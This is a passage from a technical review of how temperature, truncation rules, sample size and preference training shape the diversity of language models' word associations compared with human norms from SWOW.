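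This happens only when the software applies the temperature before the cut-off. According to Roush and colleagues, three widely used programs for running models (HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang) do so by default, but a fourth, llama.cpp, applies the cut-off first. In the worked example, applying the cut-off first would leave the same two words at every temperature. At temperature 2, the model would choose one word 79% of the time and the other 21%, and would never produce nonsense. Two researchers could therefore report the same model, temperature and top-p but get very different answers.

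Truncation rules that work well at high temperatures tend to leave little variety. Roush and colleagues recommend top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logit is within a set number of standard deviations of the highest one. Raising the temperature shrinks the logits and their standard deviation in proportion, so it doesn't change which tokens are kept. At temperature 2, programming agents that used this rule fixed 46 to 62 of 100 software problems, while the same agents with top-p or top-k fixed none. But the median number of tokens the rule kept was 1. That is ideal for writing code, where one wrong token can ruin a command, but in a word-association task it would mean the same answer nearly every time.

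The failure of top-k in that test also shows how the worked example understates the method's risks. The example has a flat tail, so the 46 surplus tokens have almost no probability. In real text, the tokens ranked just below the sensible ones are more likely than the rest of the tail, and they have thousands of chances to appear in a long answer, compared with only one or two in a one-word association.

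### Three models at four temperatures

Rodriguez and colleagues tested how temperature affects word associations, using 490 cues drawn at random from SWOW. They ran Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B 100 times per cue at each of four temperatures (0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2) and analysed only the first responses. They used temperature 1 as the default because it probably matches the training setting and so reflects the probabilities the model learned.

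The researchers measured typicality as well as variability. They started from the associative strength of response $r$ to cue $c$ and standardised it:

$$SS1(c,r) = \frac{S1(c,r) - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

$S1(c,r)$ is the strength of response $r$ to cue $c$, counting first responses only. The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the strengths of all the different responses people gave to the same cue. A response that nobody gave has a strength of zero. Standardising makes cues comparable, because a response with a 10% share might be the top answer to one cue and a distant second for another.

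The paper averages these scores in two ways. The per-token score, tok-SS1, averages over all of a model's answers to a cue, so an answer given 60 times counts 60 times. The per-type score, typ-SS1, counts each different answer once.

Suppose ten people answer a cue, and six say "sand" while the other four each give a different word. The five words have strengths of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. "Sand" therefore scores 2, each of the other words scores −0.5, and a word that nobody gave scores −1. The people's tok-SS1 is 1.0 for this cue, and their typ-SS1 is 0, as it always is.

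A model that always produced "sand" would score 2 on both measures, well above people's scores, so a higher score does not mean a better match. An equal score does not prove a match either, because a model that produced "sand" two times in three and nonsense the rest of the time would also have a tok-SS1 of 1.0.

These are the averages over the 490 cues:

| Respondent | Temperature | Different first responses per cue | tok-SS1 | typ-SS1 |
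|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 | 1.36 |
| | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| | 1.5 | 24.6 | 0.97 | −0.18 |
| | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 | 1.06 |
| | 1.5 | 16.5 | 1.41 | 0.21 |
| | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.60 | 2.54 |
| | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 | 2.45 |
| | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.52 | 2.33 |
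| | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 | 2.14 |

Every increase in temperature made every model's answers more varied and less typical. No model reached the human average for variability, although Mistral came within 12% of it at temperature 2. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that Mistral and Llama would exceed human variability at still higher temperatures.

No setting matched people on both measures. At temperature 0.3, Mistral's typicality was 1.62, almost exactly the human value, but it gave only 2.9 different responses per cue. At temperature 2, its variability was close to that of people, but its typicality had fallen to 0.63. Llama's typicality crosses the human value between temperatures 1 and 1.5. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at about 1.2, where Llama would give roughly 10 different responses per cue, about a quarter of the human number.

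The typ-SS1 scores give a rough idea of how many of the extra answers were words that people didn't give. A word that nobody gave scores minus one divided by people's own tok-SS1, or about −0.6 on a typical cue. Mistral's distinct answers at temperature 2 averaged −0.34. The answers it shared with people should average 0 or more, since models mostly pick up the stronger human responses. If so, roughly half or more of Mistral's distinct answers were words that none of the hundred people gave. Some of these may still be good associations, because a second group of a hundred people would also give some new words.

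Scores vary a lot between cues, especially for Qwen, and the averages don't show this. At temperature 1, Qwen's tok-SS1 was above 4.5 on a quarter of cues, which means it kept repeating an answer that very many people give. On other cues, where its score was below zero, Qwen was just as repetitive, but it repeated answers that few or no people give.

Temperature had little effect on how common or how concrete the models' words were. The paper compares each response's frequency in Wikipedia with that of its cue. On average, people's responses were about as frequent as the cues, while at temperature 1 Mistral's were 1.6 times as frequent, Llama's 2.6 times and Qwen's 4.7 times. Higher temperatures lowered these ratios slightly, but temperature explained at most 3.5% of the variation in any model. The effect on concreteness was even smaller and was statistically significant only for Mistral.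 So sampling at too low a temperature doesn't fully explain why the models gave more common words than people did.

The same temperature also affects different models differently. Llama at temperature 1.5 closely resembles Mistral at temperature 1, with 16.5 different responses to Mistral's 14.5 and a tok-SS1 of 1.41 to Mistral's 1.50. Comparing models at a single temperature therefore does not separate differences in their associations from differences in how sharply their probabilities peak.

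### Does model size explain the differences?

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that model size explains much of the pattern. Qwen has 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Llama has 8 billion and Mistral has 7 billion. In their view, a larger model tends to behave like one "prototypical" person who always gives the most common answer, while smaller models behave more like a group of individuals.

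Three models are too few to establish that model size affects response diversity, and the results for two of them count against it. Llama and Mistral are almost the same size, yet at temperature 1 Mistral gave more than twice as many different responses. Something other than size must cause that difference, and it could also contribute to the gap between Llama and Qwen. The models come from different companies, which used different training text and post-training. Qwen was also the only model that the researchers ran in a quantised, 8-bit version.

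Other data show no clear effect of size either. Schiekiera and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters under identical settings. The largest, phi-4, ranked fourth for different words per cue. Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, was more varied than the older Mistral 7B, though the size explanation predicts the opposite. However, this range of sizes is narrow and stops well short of 32 billion.

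The same data suggest that Qwen models may be somewhat less varied for their size, but not by enough to explain the result. Llama 3.1 8B gave 1.4 times as many different words per cue as Qwen2.5 7B. In the test by Rodriguez and colleagues, Llama gave nearly five times as many different first responses as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen at temperature 1. The measures differ, since Schiekiera and colleagues asked for five words per run, but the gap in the Rodriguez test is so much wider that it needs some further explanation, possibly model size.

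Default settings may also have truncated the sampling. The paper does not state a top-p or top-k, and model developers often supply default values that apply unless a user overrides them. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, used a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20 in its speed tests of the 2.5 series. Its example request for quantised models of the kind that Rodriguez and colleagues ran also sets top-p to 0.8.

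Whether such defaults take effect depends on how a researcher runs the model. Qwen notes in its documentation for the later Qwen3 models that vLLM reads its sampling settings from a configuration file that comes with the model. But a program that calls vLLM directly can create its own settings, and the defaults for these in vLLM's *Sampling Parameters* apply no truncation.

In the worked example, the imaginary model's most likely word has 89.9% of the probability at temperature 1, so a top-p of 0.8 keeps only that word and the model gives the same answer in every run. At temperature 2, a top-k of 20 removes nearly all of the tail, and two or four sensible words remain, depending on which cut-off the software applies first. The model would go from 1 answer to between 2 and 4, much like Qwen's rise from 1.4 to 2.6. Without truncation, it would go from about 4 answers to 90.

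Default settings could also affect the models unequally. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025) lists a top-p of 0.9 and no top-k for Llama 3.3 70B. If Llama 3.1 8B has similar defaults, they would do little to limit its sampling at temperature 2, for the reason given above, while Qwen's top-k would still limit Qwen's.

None of this proves that truncation affected the results. Qwen could simply assign a very high probability to its top answer, as Rodriguez and colleagues conclude. If a model's top answer is 1,000 times as likely as the runner-up at temperature 1, it is still about 32 times as likely at temperature 2. Claude 3.5 Haiku, to which Qwen's settings don't apply, was similarly repetitive in the data that Abramski and colleagues collected. But a strong preference for one answer and a strict cut-off produce the same kind of results,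 and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence on typicality is somewhat better. At temperature 0.3 the three models rarely gave anything but their favourite answer, so truncation hardly matters and the scores mostly show how typical that answer is of people's responses. Qwen scored 2.60, Llama 2.07 and Mistral 1.62. Larger models scored higher, but the gap between Mistral and Llama, which differ by only a billion parameters, is nearly as large as the gap between Llama and Qwen, which is four times Llama's size. Mistral 7B also dates from 2023 and the other two from 2024, so better training could also explain the ranking. A fair test would compare several sizes from one family, such as the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, with truncation switched off.

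### More words without more meanings

A higher temperature can also increase the number of different words while the range of meanings shrinks. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, found this when three copies of a model talked for 200 rounds without a set topic, at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.

The researchers compared meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. They measured how far each conversation moved from its starting point and how far apart separate conversations were. On both measures, 0 means no difference.

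| Model | Vocabulary, T = 0 to T = 2 | Distance from the start of the conversation | Distance between conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 36 times larger | 0.15 to 0.02 | 0.45 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini | 21 times larger | 0.11 to 0.03 | 0.27 to 0.04 |

Kong and colleagues describe the effect of temperature on diversity across the five settings as non-monotonic, meaning that diversity does not steadily rise or fall. No setting produced a statistically reliable increase in diversity.

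The collapse in scores at temperature 2 probably reflects incoherent text more than repeated ideas. If the model samples mostly low-probability words, every conversation becomes a jumble of unrelated words from the start. These jumbles have similar overall embeddings, however many different words each contains.

These were long conversations, and a one-word answer leaves much less room for such a breakdown. The parallel with word association is still close, because in both cases the number of different words kept rising with temperature while a measure sensitive to meaning fell. A moderate increase in temperature may still help on some tasks. *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2024) lists tuning settings such as temperature among the ways to make models' output more diverse in meaning. Its tests include the Divergent Association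 Task, where the goal is to name words as unrelated to one another as possible. In free association, a good response has some connection to the cue.

### Many current models have no temperature setting

Users cannot set the temperature of several of the newest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept custom values for temperature or top-p. It also does not return token probabilities, so researchers can estimate its distribution of answers only by sampling it repeatedly (Monte Carlo elicitation).

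Anthropic has similar restrictions. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* recommends omitting temperature, top-p and top-k for its newest public model, and some values of these settings cause an error. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed.

Some other models accept a temperature and ignore it without alerting the researcher. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains that temperature and top-p have no effect when its V4 model reasons before answering, and that setting them triggers no error. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports the same of two Gemini models, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. A researcher who ran one of these models at 0.3 and again at 1.5 would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the model's associations are unusually stable.

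Users can still choose any temperature for open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), including models that reason before they answer. Roush and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B in its reasoning mode on programming problems. At temperatures up to 1, it solved 61% to 64% of them with every truncation rule tested. At 1.3, it solved only 51% with a top-p of 0.95, but still solved 63% with several stricter rules.

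Reasoning also changes how temperature affects the final answer. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens about a cue before it answers, and each token is a separate random draw. Two runs can give different answers because their reasoning diverged, even if each run's final word had a probability near 1 once the reasoning was written. Varied reasoning can also lead to the same answer every time, such as "sand". The $p^{1/T}$ rule still describes each token of the reasoning, but it no longer predicts how often each answer will appear.

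## What do repeated runs of one model measure, and how many are enough?

Running a model repeatedly with the same prompt and settings gives an estimate of how likely it is to produce each answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, note that this estimate has a margin of error and can miss rare answers.

### How precise is a share from 100 runs?

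If a model gives a response with probability $p$, the share of $n$ runs that produce it has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a response has a probability of 0.47, its observed share in 100 runs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. In about 95% of such samples, the share would fall within two standard errors, between 37% and 57%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

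The human figures in SWOW also have sampling error, because they come from only 100 people per cue. For the cue "beach", the difference between a model's share of "sand" and the human share has a standard error of about 7 points. Mistral's 49% is therefore indistinguishable from people's 47%. Llama's 31% is a little more than two standard errors below the human figure, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

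Rare responses take more runs to detect. A response with probability $p$ has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of never appearing in $n$ runs. If $p$ is 1%, the response has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs, and it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The same formula limits what we can conclude from Qwen2.5-32B, which answered "beach" with "sand" in all 100 runs. If its other answers had a combined probability of 3%, all 100 runs would still give "sand" about 5% of the time. Qwen may have several other associations with "beach" that are too unlikely to show up reliably in 100 runs.

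### Why small samples look less varied

The expected number of different responses in $n$ runs is

$$\sum_i \left(1 - (1-p_i)^n\right)$$

Every term grows with $n$, so the count keeps rising until every possible response has appeared. Imagine a model that answers "sand" half the time, gives ten other words 3% of the time each, and gives 200 more words 0.1% of the time each. On average, samples of different sizes would look like this:

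| Runs | Standard error of the share of "sand" | Different responses | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of responses | Probability of words not yet seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 10 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 36% |
| 100 | 5 points | 30 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 63 | 3.6 | 12.0 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 137 | 3.8 | 14.3 | 7% |
| True value | – | 211 | 4.0 | 16.1 | – |

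Every row describes the same model. More runs make the estimates steadier and reveal more of its answers, but they don't make the model more varied.

Entropy gets close to its true value sooner than the count does, but it is also too low in small samples. The estimate assigns no probability to words that haven't appeared and divides their share among the words that have, so the answers look more concentrated than they are. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the same problem when researchers use repeated sampling to judge a model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary in meaning.

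In the example above, cutting the sample from 100 runs to 20 lowers the entropy by about 0.8 bits with no change in the model. Zhao and colleagues had only 20 sets of model answers per image, so they were right to worry about sample size.

Matching the sample sizes doesn't completely remove the bias, because the bias is larger when answers are more spread out. A sample of 100 considerably understates human entropy because people give many rare responses, but it barely understates the entropy of a model that nearly always gives the same response. Comparisons with equal samples therefore tend to understate the gap between people and models, so the sevenfold gap that Xiao and colleagues found for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B is more likely to be too small than too large.

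### Estimating what has not appeared

The responses that appear exactly once tell us roughly how much is missing. If $f_1$ is the number of such responses in $n$ runs, the Good-Turing estimate of coverage is

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Coverage is the combined probability of all the responses seen so far. The share of runs that gave a response seen only once estimates the probability that the next run will give a new one. In the example, 100 runs would produce about 20 of these one-off responses, so the estimated probability of unseen words is 20%, which is also the true figure.

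Estimating how many words are missing is much harder. A simple formula multiplies the number of different responses seen, $k$, by $n/(n-f_1)$. With $k = 30$ different responses in $n = 100$ runs, $f_1 = 20$ of them seen only once, it gives about 38, but the true number is 211. The formula works well if all responses are about equally likely, but in word association the unseen ones are much rarer than the rest.

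Coverage can also correct the entropy. The Chao-Shen estimator multiplies each observed share $\hat{p}_i$ by the coverage, and then divides each term by the chance that a response with that probability would have appeared in the sample:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \log_2 (\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1-(1-\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

For a typical sample of 100 runs in the example, this correction gives about 3.8 bits, compared with 3.2 uncorrected and a true value of 4.0.

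These methods need an accurate count of the responses that occur only once, $f_1$. Misspellings and nonsense inflate $f_1$ and make the unseen part look larger than it is. Dropping every response that occurs only once, as Abramski and colleagues did for one set of networks, makes the correction impossible.

### How studies chose the number of runs

Most word-association studies chose their number of runs to match human data or another task, not to reach a particular precision. Abramski and colleagues and Rodriguez and colleagues used 100 because SWOW has 100 people per cue. Xiao and colleagues ran one trial for each native speaker, an average of 86 per cue. Schiekiera and colleagues used 126 runs of five free associations, or 630 associations per cue, to roughly match the 626 from their forced-choice task, in which a model picked the two words most related to a cue from each of 313 lists.

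Matching the human sample size makes sense for comparing counts, but it doesn't make the model's figures precise. Because runs cost much less than participants, a researcher can run a model 1,000 times and average the counts from random subsets of 100. This average is still comparable with SWOW and much steadier than the count from a single set of 100.

In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (2023), Chen and Ding gave five models the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten unrelated nouns, and collected answers until the results converged. This works for an average score like theirs, but a count of different words could keep rising for thousands of runs, as in the example above.

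Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, used a statistical test to choose 190 runs. They asked six models to rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile would express various emotions. To set the number of runs, they gave every model except Qwen the same prompt 300 times. They picked a prompt likely to produce varied ratings, about feeling close to others after doing badly on an important test.

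They drew two random samples of 10 with replacement from those 300 ratings and compared them with a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be higher than the other. They did this 20 times, then did the same for samples of 20, 30 and so on up to 200. They defined the ratings as stable at the smallest sample size where all 20 comparisons gave a p-value above 0.05. That size was 190 for Gemini, and the average across models and nationalities was also 190.

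This criterion doesn't measure precision. Both samples come from the same 300 ratings, so there is no real difference to find, and the test should give a significant result about 5% of the time at every sample size. The probability that none of the 20 comparisons is significant is then $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. By the rule as described, chance would usually set the threshold at 30 runs or fewer.

The researchers' figure of 190 is much higher, so they seem to have applied a stricter rule, perhaps that all larger sizes had to pass too. But that rule would push the answer towards 200, the largest size they tested, because a chance failure is as likely at 180 runs as at 20. Under either rule, the result is weak evidence of how many runs the models need.

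The underlying mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as evidence that two samples are close, when the samples may just be too small to reveal a difference. The 190 runs may well be enough for a six-point scale, which allows few possible answers, but that doesn't show they are enough for free association.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) uses a better method, which shows directly how much each additional participant improves precision. The researchers resampled earlier data from 60 simulated participants per model, in groups of 5 to 60, and calculated the standard error of their estimates for each group size. The earlier data came from a slightly different prompt, so they had to assume that the new prompt would produce similar variation.

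How many runs are enough depends on what a researcher wants to estimate:

- Estimating a share near one half to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 runs. Getting within 5 points takes nearly 400.
- Having a 95% chance of seeing any particular 1% response takes about 300 runs.
- No fixed number is enough to list every response.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

*CogGym* (2026) compares models' answers with people's on 258 psychology experiments, which cover topics such as moral judgement and causal reasoning but not word association. It also tested the effect of more runs. For Gemma 4 26B, the fit ($R^2$) between the model's average answers and the human averages was 0.49 with 5 runs per question and 0.48 with 50, so sampling error was apparently a small part of the mismatch.

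The models' answers also varied less than people's. At temperature 1, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much across repeated runs as people's answers to the same question. The figure was 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

The spread of a model's own answers also differs from the spread it predicts for people. *CogGym* asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how a group of people would answer, and these estimates were much closer to the human distributions than the model's own repeated answers were. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the median distance for text experiments was 0.11 for the estimates and 0.29 for ten repeated runs. Ten runs is a small sample, so sampling error probably accounts for some of the difference.

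Even these direct estimates have nearly the same errors from run to run. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested how well models estimate the share of people who choose each survey answer. Across 961 items, the errors of two independent runs had a correlation of 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.94 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.95 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.96 for GPT-6 Astra. Averaging the two runs improved on the better one by only 1% to 3%. If the errors had been independent and about equally large, averaging would have halved the mean squared error.

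The wording of the prompt can affect results far more than sampling error does. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite "What is the best music album ever?" 50 times at each of three temperatures. In its ranked lists, *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* ranked first overall, and *The Dark Side of the Moon* was usually third or fourth. When they added an instruction to name just one album without explanation, *The Dark Side of the Moon* made up 90% of the answers at temperature 0.8 and *Abbey Road* the other 10%. *Sgt. Pepper's* never appeared at any temperature.

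The standard error of that 90% is about 4 points, but it covers only the random draws for that exact prompt. To estimate how much the share depends on wording, a researcher has to vary the prompt and measure the spread between versions. Most of the word-association comparisons used a single wording, so the published figures leave out the uncertainty due to wording.

Small samples can also make a change in wording look more important than it is. Garcia-Lorite and Merino counted a change in an album's share as real if it exceeded 6 points (three answers out of 50). At a share of 90%, the difference between two samples of 50 has a standard error of 6 points, so about a quarter of comparisons would exceed this threshold by chance.

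A difference is more convincing when it appears in several conditions. When the prompt added that the user was female, the share of responses naming *The Dark Side of the Moon* rose from 90% to 100% at the lowest temperature, from 88% to 96% at the middle one and from 82% to 98% at the highest. With the three temperatures pooled, the share rose from 87% to 98%, which is too large an increase to be sampling error.

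Results can also change between runs because a company can update a model without changing its name. Garcia-Lorite and Merino recommend keeping the original distribution of answers and measuring how much later distributions differ from it. One measure they use is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share in the two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

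This distance needs a baseline when it is used on word associations. Two batches of 100 runs from the imaginary model above would differ by about 0.3 on average even if the model had not changed, because each batch would include a different selection of the rare words. A researcher should therefore first compare two batches from the same version, and suspect an update only if a later batch differs from them by clearly more than they differ from each other.

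Researchers also have to assume that runs of a closed model are independent. If the company's software reused recent answers, for example, the model would look more repetitive than it is.

### Reading the probabilities directly

With an open model, a researcher can avoid sampling error by calculating the probability of each response from the token probabilities. This gives an exact value even for a one-in-a-million response, which repeated runs would almost certainly miss.

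Xiao and colleagues gave up on this because piecing together the word fragments they found would have required extra assumptions. They also saw a drawback in prompting, which tests how a model interprets an instruction and may hide associations that its internal probabilities would reveal, so they suggest combining the two methods in future work.

A researcher can avoid the fragments by starting with a list of whole words, and can then measure exactly how much of the model's probability falls on human responses. For "beach", they could take the 30 different first responses in SWOW, multiply the token probabilities for each one, including the probability that the answer ends there, and add up the results. If the total is 0.8, the other 0.2 belongs to answers that none of the hundred people gave. The calculation has to include variants such as "Sand" with a capital letter, and it doesn't reveal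 what the other answers are.

Fixed-choice questions avoid the problem because each option can have a one-token label. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Qwen3.5-9B's next-token probabilities were worth about as much as the answers of 7.0 real respondents, and the percentages it stated when asked were worth 5.7. The two methods' errors had a correlation of 0.84, so most of the error came from the model rather than the method.

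Direct calculation is much less useful for models that reason before answering, because the researcher has to sample many pieces of reasoning and average over them, which reintroduces sampling error.

### Are a hundred runs like a hundred people?

Suppose 47 people always answer "beach" with "sand" and 53 always answer "sea". In another group of 100, each person chooses between the two words at random, with a 47% chance of "sand". Apart from sampling error, the two groups look the same after one round of answers, with the same entropy and the same number of different responses.

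A second round would tell them apart. In the first group, everyone repeats their earlier answer. In the second, the chance that a person does so is

$$0.47^2 + 0.53^2 \approx 0.50$$

In both groups, two different people give the same answer about half the time. If people repeat their own earlier answers more often than they match other people's, they differ from one another in a stable way. If the two rates are equal, everyone is in effect drawing from the same distribution.

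Repeated runs of one prompt always resemble the second group, because nothing sets one run apart from the others and any two match at the same average rate. We can't tell from SWOW which group people resemble, because each person gives only one first response to a cue. The spread of its answers combines stable differences between people with variation within each person. Matching the human entropy exactly would therefore not show that a model could represent a population of individuals.

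Persona prompts might create stable differences between runs. But Xiao and colleagues ran each trial once, like the human trial it matched, so their data can't show whether a persona would give the same answer to a cue again.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran into this difference when they treated their 190 runs as 190 participants. Some prompts produced nearly the same rating every time, so Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of a questionnaire's reliability, failed because it relies on differences between participants. In an analysis of variance, every effect was statistically significant, although the effects explained very little of the variation. The researchers concluded that the runs behaved like repeated measurements of one participant. They switched to methods that compare ranks and whole distributions, but trivial differences can also become statistically significant with those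 methods if there are enough runs.

### Asking for the same association twice

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) is the clearest test of this question. It compared ten models with people who had chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person picked from 88 colour chips and did the task twice, which made it possible to separate variation within a person from variation between people.

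The researchers measured the difference between two colours, $\Delta E$, as a distance in a colour space designed to match human perception. For each word, internal variability is the distance between a person's first and second choices, and population variability is the average distance between different people's choices. Their diversity score for a word $w$ is

$$d_w = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

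where $S$ is the set of participants. On a graph of one kind of variability against the other, dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a point's distance from the line where the two are equal. The average human score was 15.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.18 to 16.58.

The formula as written is flawed because it can give the same score whether people differ from one another in a stable way or all choose at random. Suppose a word brings two colours to mind, 40 units apart. If half the people always choose one and half always choose the other, internal variability is 0 and population variability is 20, so the score is $20/\sqrt{2}$, or 14.1. If everyone instead chooses at random each time, population variability is still 20, but internal variability is 0 for half the people and 40 for the rest. Each person's internal variability is again 20 away from the population figure, so the score is still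 14.1.

Averaging the internal distances before taking the difference would fix this, giving 20 for the first group and 0 for the second. The finding that people seem to have their own colours for words doesn't depend on the flawed step, because people's internal variability was generally lower than their population variability.

The ten models all had 7 billion parameters and formed five pairs. In each pair, one model had been aligned, which here means trained on preferences expressed by people or another AI system, and the other had not.

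| Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | Starling |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma |
| Llama 2 (base model) | Llama 2 Chat |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO |

Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 participants with each model and asked each participant twice for the code of the colour they most associated with a word. They tried two ways of making the participants differ: raising the temperature from the model's default (0.7 to 1.0) to 1.5 and 2, and putting different text before the question. The text was a persona with a race, gender, age, home town and occupation, a random Wikipedia sentence, or a Wikipedia sentence with its words shuffled.

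No model reached the human score under any condition. Internal and population variability were nearly equal in every setting, as expected if all the simulated participants shared one distribution.

Changing the text before the question raised the score more than changing the temperature did, with regression coefficients of 0.294 and 0.093. Both effects were statistically significant but tiny compared with a human score of 15.82. Random and shuffled sentences increased diversity more than personas did, which suggests that the personas increased it mainly by adding noise. Random text and high temperatures also produced more invalid answers.

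The aligned models scored lower than their unaligned counterparts, with a coefficient of −0.495. This effect is also small, about 3% of the human score, and the Gemma pair did not follow the pattern when the temperature changed. The researchers excluded the base Llama 2 and Tulu 2 because they gave too many invalid answers, so only three complete pairs remained. The effect may be small because the unaligned models had little diversity to lose.

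The models came closest to people on words with an obvious colour, such as "tomato". For abstract words such as "optimism", people chose a wide range of colours, while the models used a handful, many of them conventional, such as green for "jealousy" and gold for "fame". An exception was "skin", for which people mostly chose light tones and a few of the models gave a wider range.

In a second task, the participants judged which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. One set of questions covered ten common animals and the other covered ten American politicians. A statistical model grouped participants by their pattern of judgements and estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each word. For people, the average probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

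Most models fell well short of these figures, but a few unaligned ones reached them. The paper's conclusion that no model matched human diversity is therefore slightly too strong for this task. Alignment lowered the probability by 0.079. Varying the text before the question raised it by 0.019, and a higher temperature lowered it by 0.018. The models also failed to show more diversity for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that alignment may target political topics.

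Two randomly chosen people gave the same judgement about half the time, and two simulated participants agreed about as often or less. But people's disagreements formed consistent patterns, as if some had one concept of a politician and others had another. The simulated participants' disagreements mostly showed no such patterns, so these participants were more like the group that picks "sand" or "sea" at random each time.

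## Why do models settle on so few answers?

Most researchers look first to post-training for an explanation. Murthy and colleagues found slightly less variety in models trained on preferences than in their counterparts without that training, and other teams have found much larger losses of variety in stories, poems and random numbers. Other proposed causes are the wording of the prompt, filters on offensive content, differences between written text and spontaneous association, and models' lack of a body.

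Hardly anyone has tested these explanations on word associations. The obvious test is to give SWOW cues to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to the same model after post-training, but no published study appears to have done this. Rodriguez and colleagues, Schiekiera and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues used only post-trained models, so nearly all the evidence about post-training comes from other tasks.

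### What preference training optimises

In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward function $r(y)$, which predicts how much raters would like an answer $y$ to a given prompt, then adjusts the model to raise its average reward.

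Nothing in the average reward favours variety. A model that always gives the top-scoring answer has the highest possible average, a problem that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls "distribution collapse". Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise is

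$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

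The best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r(y)$ and put the result into the objective. It simplifies to $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term is fixed, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

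For any two answers, it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If "sand" and "sea" receive the same reward, the best distribution keeps their original ratio. But *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that small differences in reward can have enormous effects. When $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.001, a value the paper describes as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two equally likely answers more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A free-association prompt has no wrong answers, but a learned reward function will rarely give two words exactly the same score.

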